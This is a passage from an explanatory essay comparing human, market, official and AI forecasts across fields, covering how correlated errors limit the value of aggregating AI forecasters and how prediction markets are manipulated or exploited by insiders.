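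Google then entered the live contests, which are a better test than a backtest. Google Research (2026) reports that its models have been at or near the top of the public flu leaderboard since November 2025 and the COVID-19 leaderboard since late 2025. That is good evidence that the backtest result was not a fluke. But Google gives ranks but not the size of any lead, and Nicholas Reich, the biostatistician who runs the leaderboards, is a consultant on its project. Google says its forecasts for RSV, another respiratory virus, did similarly well, but there is no public RSV leaderboard and the claim rests on Google's own analysis.

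Influpaint, a flu model described in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, shows how different a backtest and a live record can be. It forecasts the rest of a flu season with a method that image generators use to fill in the missing part of a picture. In backtests, under what its makers call optimal conditions, its total score was 6% better than the CDC ensemble's for 2023–24 and 19% better for 2024–25. In its first live season, 2022–23, it ranked ninth of 17, and its 50% ranges contained the true number only 36% of the time, according to a later version of the paper. Its makers improved it, and by 2024–25 it was among the top models live.

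The CDC's ensemble performed unusually poorly in 2024–25. Its 90% ranges contained the true number only 76% of the time, and it ranked 20th of 42 on total score in the comparison with Influpaint. Yet *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* places the ensemble among the top performers over the years and finds no type of model that consistently beat the others. The two rankings probably differ partly because of the scale. A plain total gives the most weight to the largest states and the worst weeks. The decade-long study, like Google's leaderboards, scored the logarithms of the numbers, so a forecast that is 10% too high gets about the same penalty in Wyoming as in California. A hospital manager in a large state who has to plan for the peak might care more about the plain total.

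The CDC's forecasts now include AI too. *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's model among the contributors to the agency's flu forecast. As with hurricanes, a reader who follows the official forecast is already partly following an AI forecast. A reader who wants a single source for the coming weeks can reasonably use the ensemble, because the best model in one season has not reliably been the best in the next. Caution is still warranted near a peak, since the COVID-19 version of the ensemble has a poor record at turning points.

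For forecasts further ahead, the CDC relies more on expert judgement. In August 2025 it expected the coming season's combined peak for COVID-19, flu and RSV to be within 20% of the previous one. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports a peak of 16.6 hospitalisations per 100,000 people, which was within that range at 15% below the previous year's 19.5. The forecast for COVID-19 alone was badly off. The experts had expected a peak similar to the last one or higher, but it fell by more than half, from 4.2 to 2.0. This mistake didn't show in the combined figure because flu made up most of it.

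The CDC also judged its RSV forecast a success, although the result was slightly outside the range it had predicted. It had expected a peak within 20% of the last one. The peak fell 23%, from 3.9 to 3.0, which the CDC describes as approximately 20% lower. Rounding in the published figures can't account for the difference. The miss hardly matters for public health, but it shows why someone other than the forecaster should apply the resolution criteria.

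The Metaculus crowd did no better than the CDC on the one comparable question. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update January 2026* (2026) reports that the crowd raised its probability of a high-severity flu season from 25% to 40% in a month. Flu admissions had already peaked in the last week of December, and the CDC classed the season as moderate, as its own outlook had expected. The change worsened the crowd's Brier score from 0.06 to 0.16, but one question isn't enough to show that the agency forecasts flu better than the crowd.

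### Inflation, growth and interest rates

In 2000, Christina and David Romer compared the inflation forecasts that the Federal Reserve's staff and commercial firms made from 1970 to 1991. They found that a firm that could see the staff's forecast would have done best to discard its own almost entirely. This is a rare real case in which preemption would have worked among professionals. But when Antonello D'Agostino and Karl Whelan repeated the comparison for 1992–2001, they found the staff ahead only on inflation, and only over a very short horizon. The public couldn't have used the staff's forecasts anyway, because the Fed delayed publishing them.

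For growth forecasts, it seems to make little difference whether a reader follows an official body or private economists. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani compared forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 and found the two groups' numbers virtually identical. Both missed the scale of most recessions until the year was nearly over, so checking one against the other offers little protection against mistakes.

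Prediction markets have a shorter record. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (2026), Anthony Diercks, Jared Dean Katz and Jonathan Wright found that Kalshi prices predicted headline inflation significantly better than the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg, and core inflation and unemployment about as well. These forecasts cover only a few years of monthly data and figures due for release within weeks, so the results give little evidence of how well markets predict inflation two years ahead, which matters more to someone choosing a mortgage.

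Interest rates are different because the central bank decides them. When the Fed's policymakers publish the rates they expect to set, they are partly stating a plan, which they know better than anyone else, though they know no more than others about the shocks that may change it. Diercks and colleagues found that the outcome Kalshi traders thought most likely on the day before each Fed meeting always happened. This is less impressive than it sounds because officials usually signal their decisions in advance.

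Tests of language models against economists have mostly been backtests. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici, at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, had Google's PaLM forecast US inflation for 2019 to 2023 as if from earlier dates. Its errors were smaller than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years and at almost every horizon. Inflation rose far more than economists expected in this period, so a model that had read about the surge would have had a large advantage. *The Memorization Problem* (2025), by Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues, showed that language models can recall past economic figures exactly, even when told to ignore them.

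The live evidence is indirect because it doesn't compare AI with professional economists. AI systems have overtaken superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions, which include economic indicators, and bots did slightly better than the Pros on numerical questions in FutureEval. An AI forecast of next month's inflation is probably about as good as the economists' consensus, but readers can get the consensus for free.

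### Elections

Elections produce clear results, but few of them. In the comparison that Good Judgment published after the November 2026 midterms, its superforecasters beat Polymarket by 0.015 in Brier score over 16 Senate races. With the standard deviation of 0.15 used earlier, that lead is less than half a standard error. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 400 unrelated races. The United States holds about 34 Senate races every two years, so collecting 400 would take more than two decades, and races held on the same day are related.

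Statistical models that combine polls with economic data and past results have been about as accurate as markets in recent national contests, and sometimes both have been wrong about the same contest. Before the 2022 midterms, the model from the website FiveThirtyEight gave Republicans a 59% chance of winning the Senate, and betting markets gave them about 70%, but the Democrats kept it. In 2024 the main models put Kamala Harris and Donald Trump almost level, while Polymarket gave Trump about 60%, and he won. Across the two elections, the models' average Brier score was about 0.30 and the markets' about 0.33. A forecaster who answered 50% both times would have done better than both, with a score of 0.25. Two outcomes are far too few to show much about the accuracy of the models or the markets.

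Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from larger samples. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by a university, with 964 polls from five presidential elections. The market price was closer to the final result 74% of the time. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien replied that polls measure how people would vote today, not how the election will turn out. Early leads tend to shrink, and when Erikson and Wlezien adjusted the polls for that, the polls beat the market. So a market predicts better than a raw poll, but it has no clear advantage over a well-built model that uses polls.

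Markets also differ in accuracy. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied more than 2,500 political markets from the last weeks of the 2024 campaign and judged 93% of those on PredictIt to be accurate, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, which had by far the most money at stake. Readers who hear that "the markets" favour a candidate therefore have reason to ask which one.

Expert raters, such as those at the *Cook Political Report*, put each race in a category like "toss-up" or "leans Democratic". To score these ratings, someone has to assign each category a probability, and the choice of probabilities can decide the result. Suppose a rater called six of 16 races toss-ups and correctly named the favourite in the other ten. If we count a toss-up as 50% and a favourite as 90%, her Brier score is (6 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.01)/16, or 0.10, about the same as Polymarket's 0.101 on the Senate races of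 2026. Her score would be that low mostly because of races that everyone knew were easy. An AI forecaster's score on the midterms would have the same problem, so the useful comparison is on the handful of races where sources disagreed, as they did in Iowa.

### Intelligence analysts

Superforecasters became known for their geopolitical forecasts. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the other academic teams so clearly that IARPA stopped funding the others after two years. In 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the superforecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read classified material.

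This figure refers to Brier scores, though people often repeat it as if it meant that amateurs were right 30% more often. If two forecasters are perfectly calibrated and each is equally sure of all their own answers, one with a score of 0.20 is right about 72% of the time and one with a score 30% lower, 0.14, is right about 83% of the time, which is still a large gap.

The cause of the Good Judgment Project's roughly 30% lead over intelligence analysts is in dispute. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in 2022 and found that the figure came from comparing the project's best statistical method for combining forecasts with a prediction market that the intelligence services ran for their own staff. When the project pooled its volunteers' views through a prediction market, the result was much closer to the analysts'. The lead may therefore come more from how the team combined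 forecasts than from who made them. The analysts' market was also a side activity for them, and few of them may have tried hard at it.

Other evidence is more favorable to the analysts. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and their main fault was underconfidence, which a simple correction reduced. But their questions were different from the tournament's and may have been easier, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

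In 2018, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared the intelligence services' prediction market with their written reports on the same questions. The reports rarely contained probabilities, so the researchers asked readers to estimate the probability each report implied. The market's forecasts were more accurate. Mandel objected that it was too soon to conclude this, partly because the result depended on how readers interpreted the prose. His criticism of the study seems right, but it also suggests a reason to prefer numerical forecasts, since policymakers have to interpret the same prose.

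An AI forecaster that matches superforecasters on public questions might therefore match analysts on those questions too. The inference is weakest on questions where secret evidence matters most, such as whether a government has already ordered an attack. An analyst with an intercepted message has decisive evidence that the AI forecaster could not find by searching. Secret information probably helps less on slower questions, such as whether a president will still be in office next year, so an accurate AI forecast deserves more weight against an official assessment there.

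### The evidence by field

The table lists the source with the better record for each kind of question. Where the evidence is thin, another season or election could easily change which source leads.

| Question | Source with the better record | Size of the lead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane track | DeepMind's model | In 2025, errors 15–18% smaller in the Atlantic at one to three days and 22–27% smaller in the eastern Pacific at four to five; up to 30% smaller at five days in 2026 | Two live seasons, with few Atlantic hurricanes in 2026 |
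| Hurricane strength | Official forecast in the eastern Pacific, neither in the Atlantic | Official errors 7–21% smaller in the eastern Pacific | One full live season and part of another |
| Flu and COVID-19 admissions in the next few weeks | Google's AI models, probably | About 10% on COVID-19 in a backtest; size of the live lead unclear | One backtested season and one live season |
| Next inflation figure | Prediction market | Significant on headline inflation, about level on core inflation | A few years of monthly releases |
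| Growth a year ahead | Neither official nor private economists | Virtually none | 63 countries, 1992–2014 |
| US Senate races | Superforecasters over Polymarket, by a margin that may be luck | 0.015 in Brier score | 16 related races |
| Geopolitical events | Superforecasters over intelligence analysts; AI indirectly | About 30% in Brier score, perhaps mostly from the pooling method | One tournament, 2011–15 |

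## How many independent opinions an aggregate contains

Consulting more sources makes a forecast more trustworthy only if those sources would have disagreed had they been wrong. A reader who can't find one source with a clearly better record relies on this condition if she consults several and trusts the figure they roughly agree on. She also relies on it if she assumes that a forecast pooled from 274 bots is safer than one pooled from ten.

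### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

Suppose the best possible forecast from the available evidence gives an event a 70% chance. If one forecaster says 60% and another says 80%, each is off by 10 points and their average is exactly right. If they say 80% and 84%, their average is off by 12 points, and adding more forecasters who make the same mistake won't reduce that error.

The correlation of errors, r, measures how much two forecasters' mistakes go together. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they move in step. When n equally good forecasters all have the same correlation r with one another, averaging them divides the expected squared error of a single forecaster by

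n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The effective number of independent opinions in an aggregate of n forecasters is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. Ten forecasters count as 5.3 independent ones if r is 0.1, but only 1.6 if r is 0.6. At 0.6, even a hundred forecasters count as only 1.7, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. The formula leaves out any bias that all the forecasters share, such as a habit of overrating the chance that something will happen, and averaging their forecasts does not reduce it.

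A related result, which holds exactly for any single question, is that the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their forecasts around the average. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to explain why mixed teams do well. If three forecasters say 50%, 70% and 90% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The spread is 0.027, so the squared error of their 70% average is 0.09. The average forecast therefore never has a larger squared error than its members have on average, though here its error is much larger than that of the forecaster who said 90%.

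### Goldman's followers and Coady's reply

Goldman reached a similar conclusion about experts by imagining a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from them.

A source's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is to assert a claim if the claim is true than if it is false. Starting from even odds, a source with a ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A second source's ratio is its chance of agreeing with the first if the claim is true, divided by its chance of agreeing if the claim is false. A source that always agrees with the first has a ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 80%. Goldman points out that a follower who agrees with the first source only 80% of the time also adds nothing, provided that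 the rate of agreement is the same whether the first source is right or wrong.

Most real sources are partly independent. Agreement from a second source that agrees with the first 95% of the time when the claim is true and 85% of the time when it is false has a likelihood ratio of 1.12, which raises a probability of 80% to 82%. Agreement from a fully independent source as good as the first would raise it to 94%. The partly independent source is much more informative when it disagrees. It does so 5% of the time when the claim is true and 15% of the time when it is false, so its disagreement divides the odds by three and lowers the probability from 80% to 57%.

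Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can deserve some weight. Its holder may have reached it by a separate route, as when two scientists run different experiments. Or she may have checked the first expert's reasons for flaws he had not considered and found the reasons sound. John Pollock suggested to him that, with no evidence either way, people should assume experts are independent and simply count them. Goldman thought this too generous, because people in one field often learn from the same third party. He concluded that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on one another.

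*When experts disagree* (Coady, 2007) rejects the idea that a wholly dependent second opinion should never move the listener. It argues that Goldman's formal proof needs an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing. A case in Coady's favour would be people who watch several weather forecasters for years, then keep following one and drop the others. The size of his following is evidence of his accuracy, even if none of his followers knows any meteorology. Goldman's calculation begins after the followers have chosen their leader, so it leaves out the evidence their choice provides. The size of a following is most informative where followers can see results. Millions of people use a chatbot because it came with their phone, so its popularity is weak evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

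Coady gives only a qualified defence of going by the numbers, and he uses information cascades to show that there is some truth in Goldman's principle. Suppose people choose one after another between two restaurants, one of which is better. Each has a private hint that is right two times in three, and each can see what earlier customers chose. If the first two pick the same place, a third whose hint favours the other should ignore it, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. A restaurant with a hundred customers may therefore reflect only two customers' hints, and it is the better one 80% of the time. This can happen even when everyone chooses sensibly and nobody is a slavish follower. A forecasting website that shows members the crowd's current forecast before they enter their own runs the same risk.

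When two sources both forecast 80%, the right combined forecast depends on whether they are independent. If the second source only reflects the first, the combined forecast should stay at 80%. If each started from even odds and had separate evidence, it should be closer to 94%. Some builders allow for this by pushing the average away from 50%, which they call extremizing. But an adjustment that suits independent forecasters will make the aggregate overconfident if the forecasters follow one another. A shared starting point also counts only once. Where it rains on 80% of days, two forecasts of an 80% chance of rain add no information beyond the climate.

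### What AI systems get wrong together

In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six language models from six companies seven questions about each of the 104 matches in the 2026 football World Cup. The models answered before kickoff and could search the web. Together with some questions about the whole tournament, this produced 4,494 scored predictions. On average, the models predicted the result (win, draw or loss) correctly 63.9% of the time. Always picking the bookmaker's favourite would have been right 64.4% of the time, and each model picked the favourite in 86–90% of matches.

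A majority vote of the six models was right in 68 matches, one more than the bookmaker's favourite and one fewer than the best single model. Compared with the average model, the vote was right in about four more matches on the handicap bet and about four fewer on whether a match would have more than 2.5 goals. Voting should have helped a lot if the models' errors had been unrelated, since five independent voters who are each right 64% of the time on a yes-or-no question are right 75% of the time by majority vote.

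Some of this agreement came from the design, because every model read the same files on the teams and the same bookmaker's line. Some of it was good sense, since any competent forecaster would back a much stronger team. A forecaster who has to name one result should also seldom pick a draw, because it is seldom the most likely of the three. This could explain why the models predicted 8–14 draws when 27 occurred, which Wang and colleagues count as a shared weakness.

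A second study of the same tournament rules out one of these explanations. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models do their own research and give probabilities. The models still made the same pick in 92% of matches. Each model's probability that the first-named team would win correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the bookmakers' odds, and none beat the odds on Brier score. Google's Gemini, one of the four, mentioned the betting market in only 12% of its forecasts. It may have used the odds without mentioning them or worked out similar numbers from the same news, and its written reasons don't show which.

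When the four models disagreed, they always split three to one, and always on a match that the market had priced close to even. A dissent in such a match is no more informative than a coin toss, unlike the near-follower's dissent in the odds example. Three of the four models also lost money on bets against the market's favourite, and the fourth made only five such bets.

Agreement on right answers is weak evidence about whether models are independent, so researchers also study their wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models when both were wrong on standard test questions. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so pooling may add less as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*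 (2026), models that got an exam question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models answered correctly, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors that older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made on 568 resolved Metaculus questions without web search. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.2, ten people count as about 3.6 independent forecasters.

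The figure of 0.77 probably overstates the problem, because Spiro measures each error as the distance from the outcome, which includes luck. If a fair coin lands tails, everyone who sensibly gave heads 50% is off by 50 points in the same direction, even if nobody copied anyone else. The Metaculus crowd's own Brier score on these questions was 0.084. Even if all of that was unforeseeable chance, the correlation between the models' remaining errors would be 0.5 to 0.6 by a rough calculation. Three models would then still count as only about one and a half independent opinions.

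Official aggregates have the same weakness. The CDC's COVID-19 forecasts combined models from dozens of teams. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) sorted these models into families with very similar errors. One family had 14 members with an average correlation of 0.86, so by the formula they amount to about 1.15 independent opinions.

### Mixing models

Builders can raise the effective number of independent opinions by choosing models that make different mistakes. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting start-up Mantic, tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. They used a score that gives 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while mixing in a smaller model they had trained on forecasting questions gained about 2.7.

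Their best team used that smaller model twice and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 once each. Grok ranked only third on its own, but leaving it out worsened the team's score by 1.7 points. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini worsened it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. The ranking is more believable than the size of the gains, since the researchers picked the best of 101 teams on the same questions they used to score it. Metaculus reports that the highest-placed open-source bot in its spring tournament also included Grok as a model with a low correlation to the others.

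Differences between models improve an aggregate only if the models make different errors. A model that answered at random would differ from the others without improving the forecast. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) therefore defines diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than a spread of opinions. Douven asked 15 models about questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, without letting them search. He used 160 older questions to learn each model's weight, then tested the weights on 94 newer ones. The weighted forecast beat every single model and all the simple averages. A plain statistical formula did about as well as a neural network, so the gain seems to come from the weights themselves. All the aggregates were still much less accurate than the market.

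*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that discussion also improves the accuracy of groups of different models, but not of groups made up of copies of one model. Giving each member different evidence helps keep the group from herding. Asking the same chatbot ten times and averaging the answers reduces the randomness of single runs, but it still gives the reader only one forecaster's opinion.

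### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

In the summer 2026 round of FutureEval, a team of the ten best bots came within 0.26 points of the Pros. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In the spring round, the best bot scored −4.5 on its own, and teams of two to ten scored around −2, with differences too small to show which size was best. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at around 50 members.

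The larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. Correlation alone cannot explain the decline, because if every new bot were as good as the first ten, the effective number of opinions would keep rising, though very slowly. But adding weaker bots hurts this much only when their errors are correlated with everyone else's. The table gives the expected squared error of an average as a multiple of one good forecaster's.

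| Team | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | Related errors (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| One good forecaster | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten good forecasters | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Ten good, plus 90 equally good | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Ten good, plus 90 whose errors are twice as large | 0.04 | 2.18 |

Adding even 90 poor forecasters to a team of ten good ones improves it if their errors are unrelated, because the mistakes cancel, which is how a crowd of amateurs can be accurate. If the errors are related, the team does more than three times worse than the ten good forecasters alone, and worse than any one of the ten. Weak bots probably share many errors, such as staying too close to 50% or missing the same news.

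The number of members in an AI aggregate is therefore a poor guide to its quality. The way the organisers chose or weighted the members is a better guide.

### Prices and official forecasts as inputs

AI forecasters often read other people's forecasts before making their own. ForecastBench's organisers give entrants the market price for each market question. Dominus compared runs in which ForecastBench's own models saw the price with runs in which they did not. Without the price, their median index was 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50%. With it, their median was 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged.

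Some entries come close to copying the market price. One anonymous system near the top of the table was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its forecasts. Good Judgment points to a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, and the prices it had seen. Dominus warns that resemblance does not prove copying. About half the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecast would be close to the price.

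In other cases, the AI's rationale makes its reliance on the market clear. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on Federal Reserve decisions. For the April 2026 meeting, the system's rationale said that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this point. The superforecasters on ForecastBench also had access to market prices, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

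A reader who combines forecasts can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a market gives an event 80% and an AI forecaster gives it 82%. If she starts from even odds and treats the forecasts as independent, she multiplies their odds, 4 and 4.6, and ends up 95% sure. But if the AI started with the market price and adjusted it slightly, the two forecasts together support a probability of only about 80%.

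When one source had access to the other's forecast, choosing between them is normally better than combining them. The later source is the better choice if its changes to the earlier forecast have improved accuracy in the past, and the earlier source is better otherwise. Most ForecastBench entries were less accurate than the price they were given, so the price itself would usually be the better choice.

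An AI forecaster that takes account of the market, the official outlook and this morning's news may well be the best single source available. Its dependence on those sources matters only when a reader treats their agreement with its forecast as independent confirmation.

The same goes for official forecasts. An AI forecaster asked about the El Niño record will almost certainly find the Climate Prediction Center's bulletin. If the AI then forecasts 60%, the farmer has probably received the agency's forecast twice. If it forecasts 85%, it differs from the agency's current figure, but perhaps only because it relied on the October article that gave the agency's figure as 83%. Its forecast would then look like an independent opinion but repeat the agency's earlier one.

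Google's models also feed into the official hurricane and flu forecasts. Someone who checks a storm track with the National Hurricane Center, Google DeepMind and a chatbot that looks up both may therefore have little more than one independent opinion.

Human crowds may be less affected so far. Spiro studied 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted, but no more than its general movement towards the truth could explain. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it measured, so it does not rule out some influence. In a comparison of only five topics, Spiro also found hints that people and models made similar errors even before ChatGPT, perhaps because the models had learned from what people wrote. If so, people and models can make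 similar errors without seeing each other's forecasts.

### What a reader can check

The underlying language model is often the easiest thing to find out about a forecaster. Aitchison and colleagues note that the top AI forecasting systems still rely mainly on off-the-shelf language models. Several brands of forecast may therefore share one model and differ only in how they search and average. Agreement between two services that use the same model is weak confirmation. If a company won't say which model it uses, the reader should allow for the possibility that it is the same one as other services use.

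Readers can next compare the source lists. Two forecasts that cite the same bulletin or market page share that input, even if their rationales differ. The dates of the sources also matter, since a forecast may depend on an official figure that has since changed. Gemini's World Cup forecasts showed that a market price missing from the rationale may still have influenced the forecast. A reader using an AI forecaster can ask it to leave out markets and other forecasts, then see how far the answer moves. This blind version will often be less accurate, so it is better for judging how much the AI adds than as a final number.

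Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, so agreement between the two teams is more meaningful than agreement between an AI and a public market, which the AI may have seen. ForecastBench publishes a separate table that excludes models that had access to market prices. A forecast made the day before an official announcement also cannot have copied it.

Past disagreements are harder to find but more revealing. An AI forecaster that has often differed from the market by ten percentage points or more and been closer to the truth adds something the market doesn't. A good score is not evidence of this if the forecaster has hardly ever differed from the market.

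For a reader who can't find out any of this, a reasonable default is to consult one AI and one good forecaster of a different kind instead of two AIs, unless that forecaster asked an AI first. If two AI forecasts are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second adds about a quarter of an independent opinion to the first. An equally skilled human forecaster whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 with the AI's would add two-thirds.

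## How a forecast can be manipulated, and how to tell

Checking a second source protects a reader better against honest mistakes in the first than against deliberate manipulation, because traders and AI forecasters read much of the same news, and one false story could move a market price and an AI forecast in the same direction. She can judge the risk of manipulation for any source by asking who would gain if the public believed a wrong number, how much money or effort it would take to move the number, and who would notice.

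The official El Niño forecast would be hard to manipulate. An insurer might sell more flood cover if farmers believed the chance of El Niño was 85% instead of 60%. But to change the official figure, it would have to corrupt a team of government scientists, and other countries' weather services, which watch the same ocean, would notice. By contrast, moving the price in a market with a dozen traders may take only a few dollars, and perhaps nobody is watching.

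### Pushing a market price

Suppose a campaign wants its candidate to look like the favourite and buys contracts until the price rises from 50 to 60 cents. If the real chance is still 50%, anyone who knows that can sell to the campaign at 60 cents and expect to make 10 cents on each contract. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models this situation. Manipulators lose money to better-informed traders, so the prospect of manipulation gives more people a reason to become well informed. If the other traders don't know which way the manipulator wants to push the price, prices can be more accurate on average than they would be without manipulation.

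In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that a manipulator's purchase moves the price once everyone else has decided what to do. The benefit comes from the extra traders who join the market to win the manipulator's money. The argument therefore requires people who know better than the manipulator, can afford to bet against him, and are paying attention.

In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues tested observers who, like an ordinary reader, had only the market price to guide them. Some traders had a stake in what the observers forecast and tried to move the price, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. In other laboratory markets, well-funded manipulators whose only aim was to mislead observers succeeded.

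Attacks on large political markets have usually failed to last. On 15 October 2004, someone sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price on TradeSports, then the most influential market on the race, fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) found that the price recovered within the hour. In New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, party workers openly bet on their own candidates, and prices recovered within days. When Rhode and Strumpf placed random bets on the Iowa market in 2000, the effect typically wore off within hours. The seller in 2004 would have lost more than a tenth of the stake by buying the contracts back. But the attack was a cheap way to get publicity, since it took only about $20,000 and was reported in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost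 $200,000.

Small markets recover much more slowly. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) took 817 markets on Manifold, raised the price by 5 points in some, lowered it by 5 in others and left the rest alone. The 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets had narrowed to 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 points after 60 days. The markets had 27 traders on average, and no push cost more than about $2 at the rate Manifold then used to convert its currency into donations. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders, and where the same question appeared on Metaculus, which gave traders another forecast to check against. The size of the push may matter too, since a price 5 points too high looks believable and traders are less likely to correct it than a fall from 54 to 10 in minutes.

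### The large bets on Trump in 2024

A French trader staked about $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket before the 2024 election. According to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), this temporarily pushed up Trump's odds, and many people suspected an attempt to make him look like a winner. But the trader told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had paid for private polls asking people how their neighbours would vote. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Trump's chances averaged 57–60% over the final month on exchanges with no limit on bets, and 53% on PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850. Trump won, so the exchanges without limits scored better, though one election is weak evidence.

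A reader can learn little from the price alone, because a rich trader with good information and a rich trader with a political motive buy the same contracts. In 2012, one trader placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney on the exchange Intrade in the last two weeks of the campaign, and lost close to $4 million. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examined every trade in that market and could not settle whether this was manipulation or a sincere mistake. A cap on bets restrains both kinds of trader, but it also restrains the people who would bet against a manipulator.

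Heavy trading does not guarantee accuracy either. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) puts the money traded on Polymarket's main Trump contract at $818 million. A week before the vote, the contract stood at 67 cents, implying a 67% chance that Trump would win. The same day, Polymarket gave him only a 28% chance of winning the popular vote, which he also won.

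### Bets by people who already know

Some unexplained price moves come from insiders. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* alleges that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, bet about $33,000 on related contracts and made about $410,000. He pleaded not guilty (ABC News, *Special forces soldier who won $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture*, 2026). Polymarket said it had spotted the trading and alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026, six new Polymarket accounts made about $1.2 million from bets on the American and Israeli strike on Iran. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) reports that one of them placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike.

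Insiders usually move a price towards the truth, so their bets help a reader who only wants an accurate number, but only after the bets are placed. Anyone who looked at the Iran market just before that first bet saw 17%, though the order to strike had presumably already gone out. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that long-shot bets on military markets won 52% of the time. Fairly priced long shots would win much less often, so a low price on a military action probably needs an upward correction, though a modest one, since many of the winning bets may have been on the same few events.

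Insiders also make a market's crowd look better informed than it is. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an estimate that about 3% of Polymarket accounts are responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the correct answer. When those accounts know nothing about a question, the price may reflect only everyone else's guesses.

### Moving the event or the ruling on it

People can also profit by changing an outcome or the record of it. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words that people had bet he would say. He was joking and the sums were small, but anyone who controls an outcome can do the same with a larger contract.

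Manipulating how a bet is settled can be easier than changing the event itself. Fabian (2026), military correspondent of the *Times of Israel*, describes in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* what happened after he reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground on 10 March. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the contract's rules an intercepted missile did not count. People who had bet against a strike told him to change his report to say that interceptor fragments, not a missile, had hit the ground. They forged an email in which he agreed, offered him money and then threatened his life. He refused and went to the police, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

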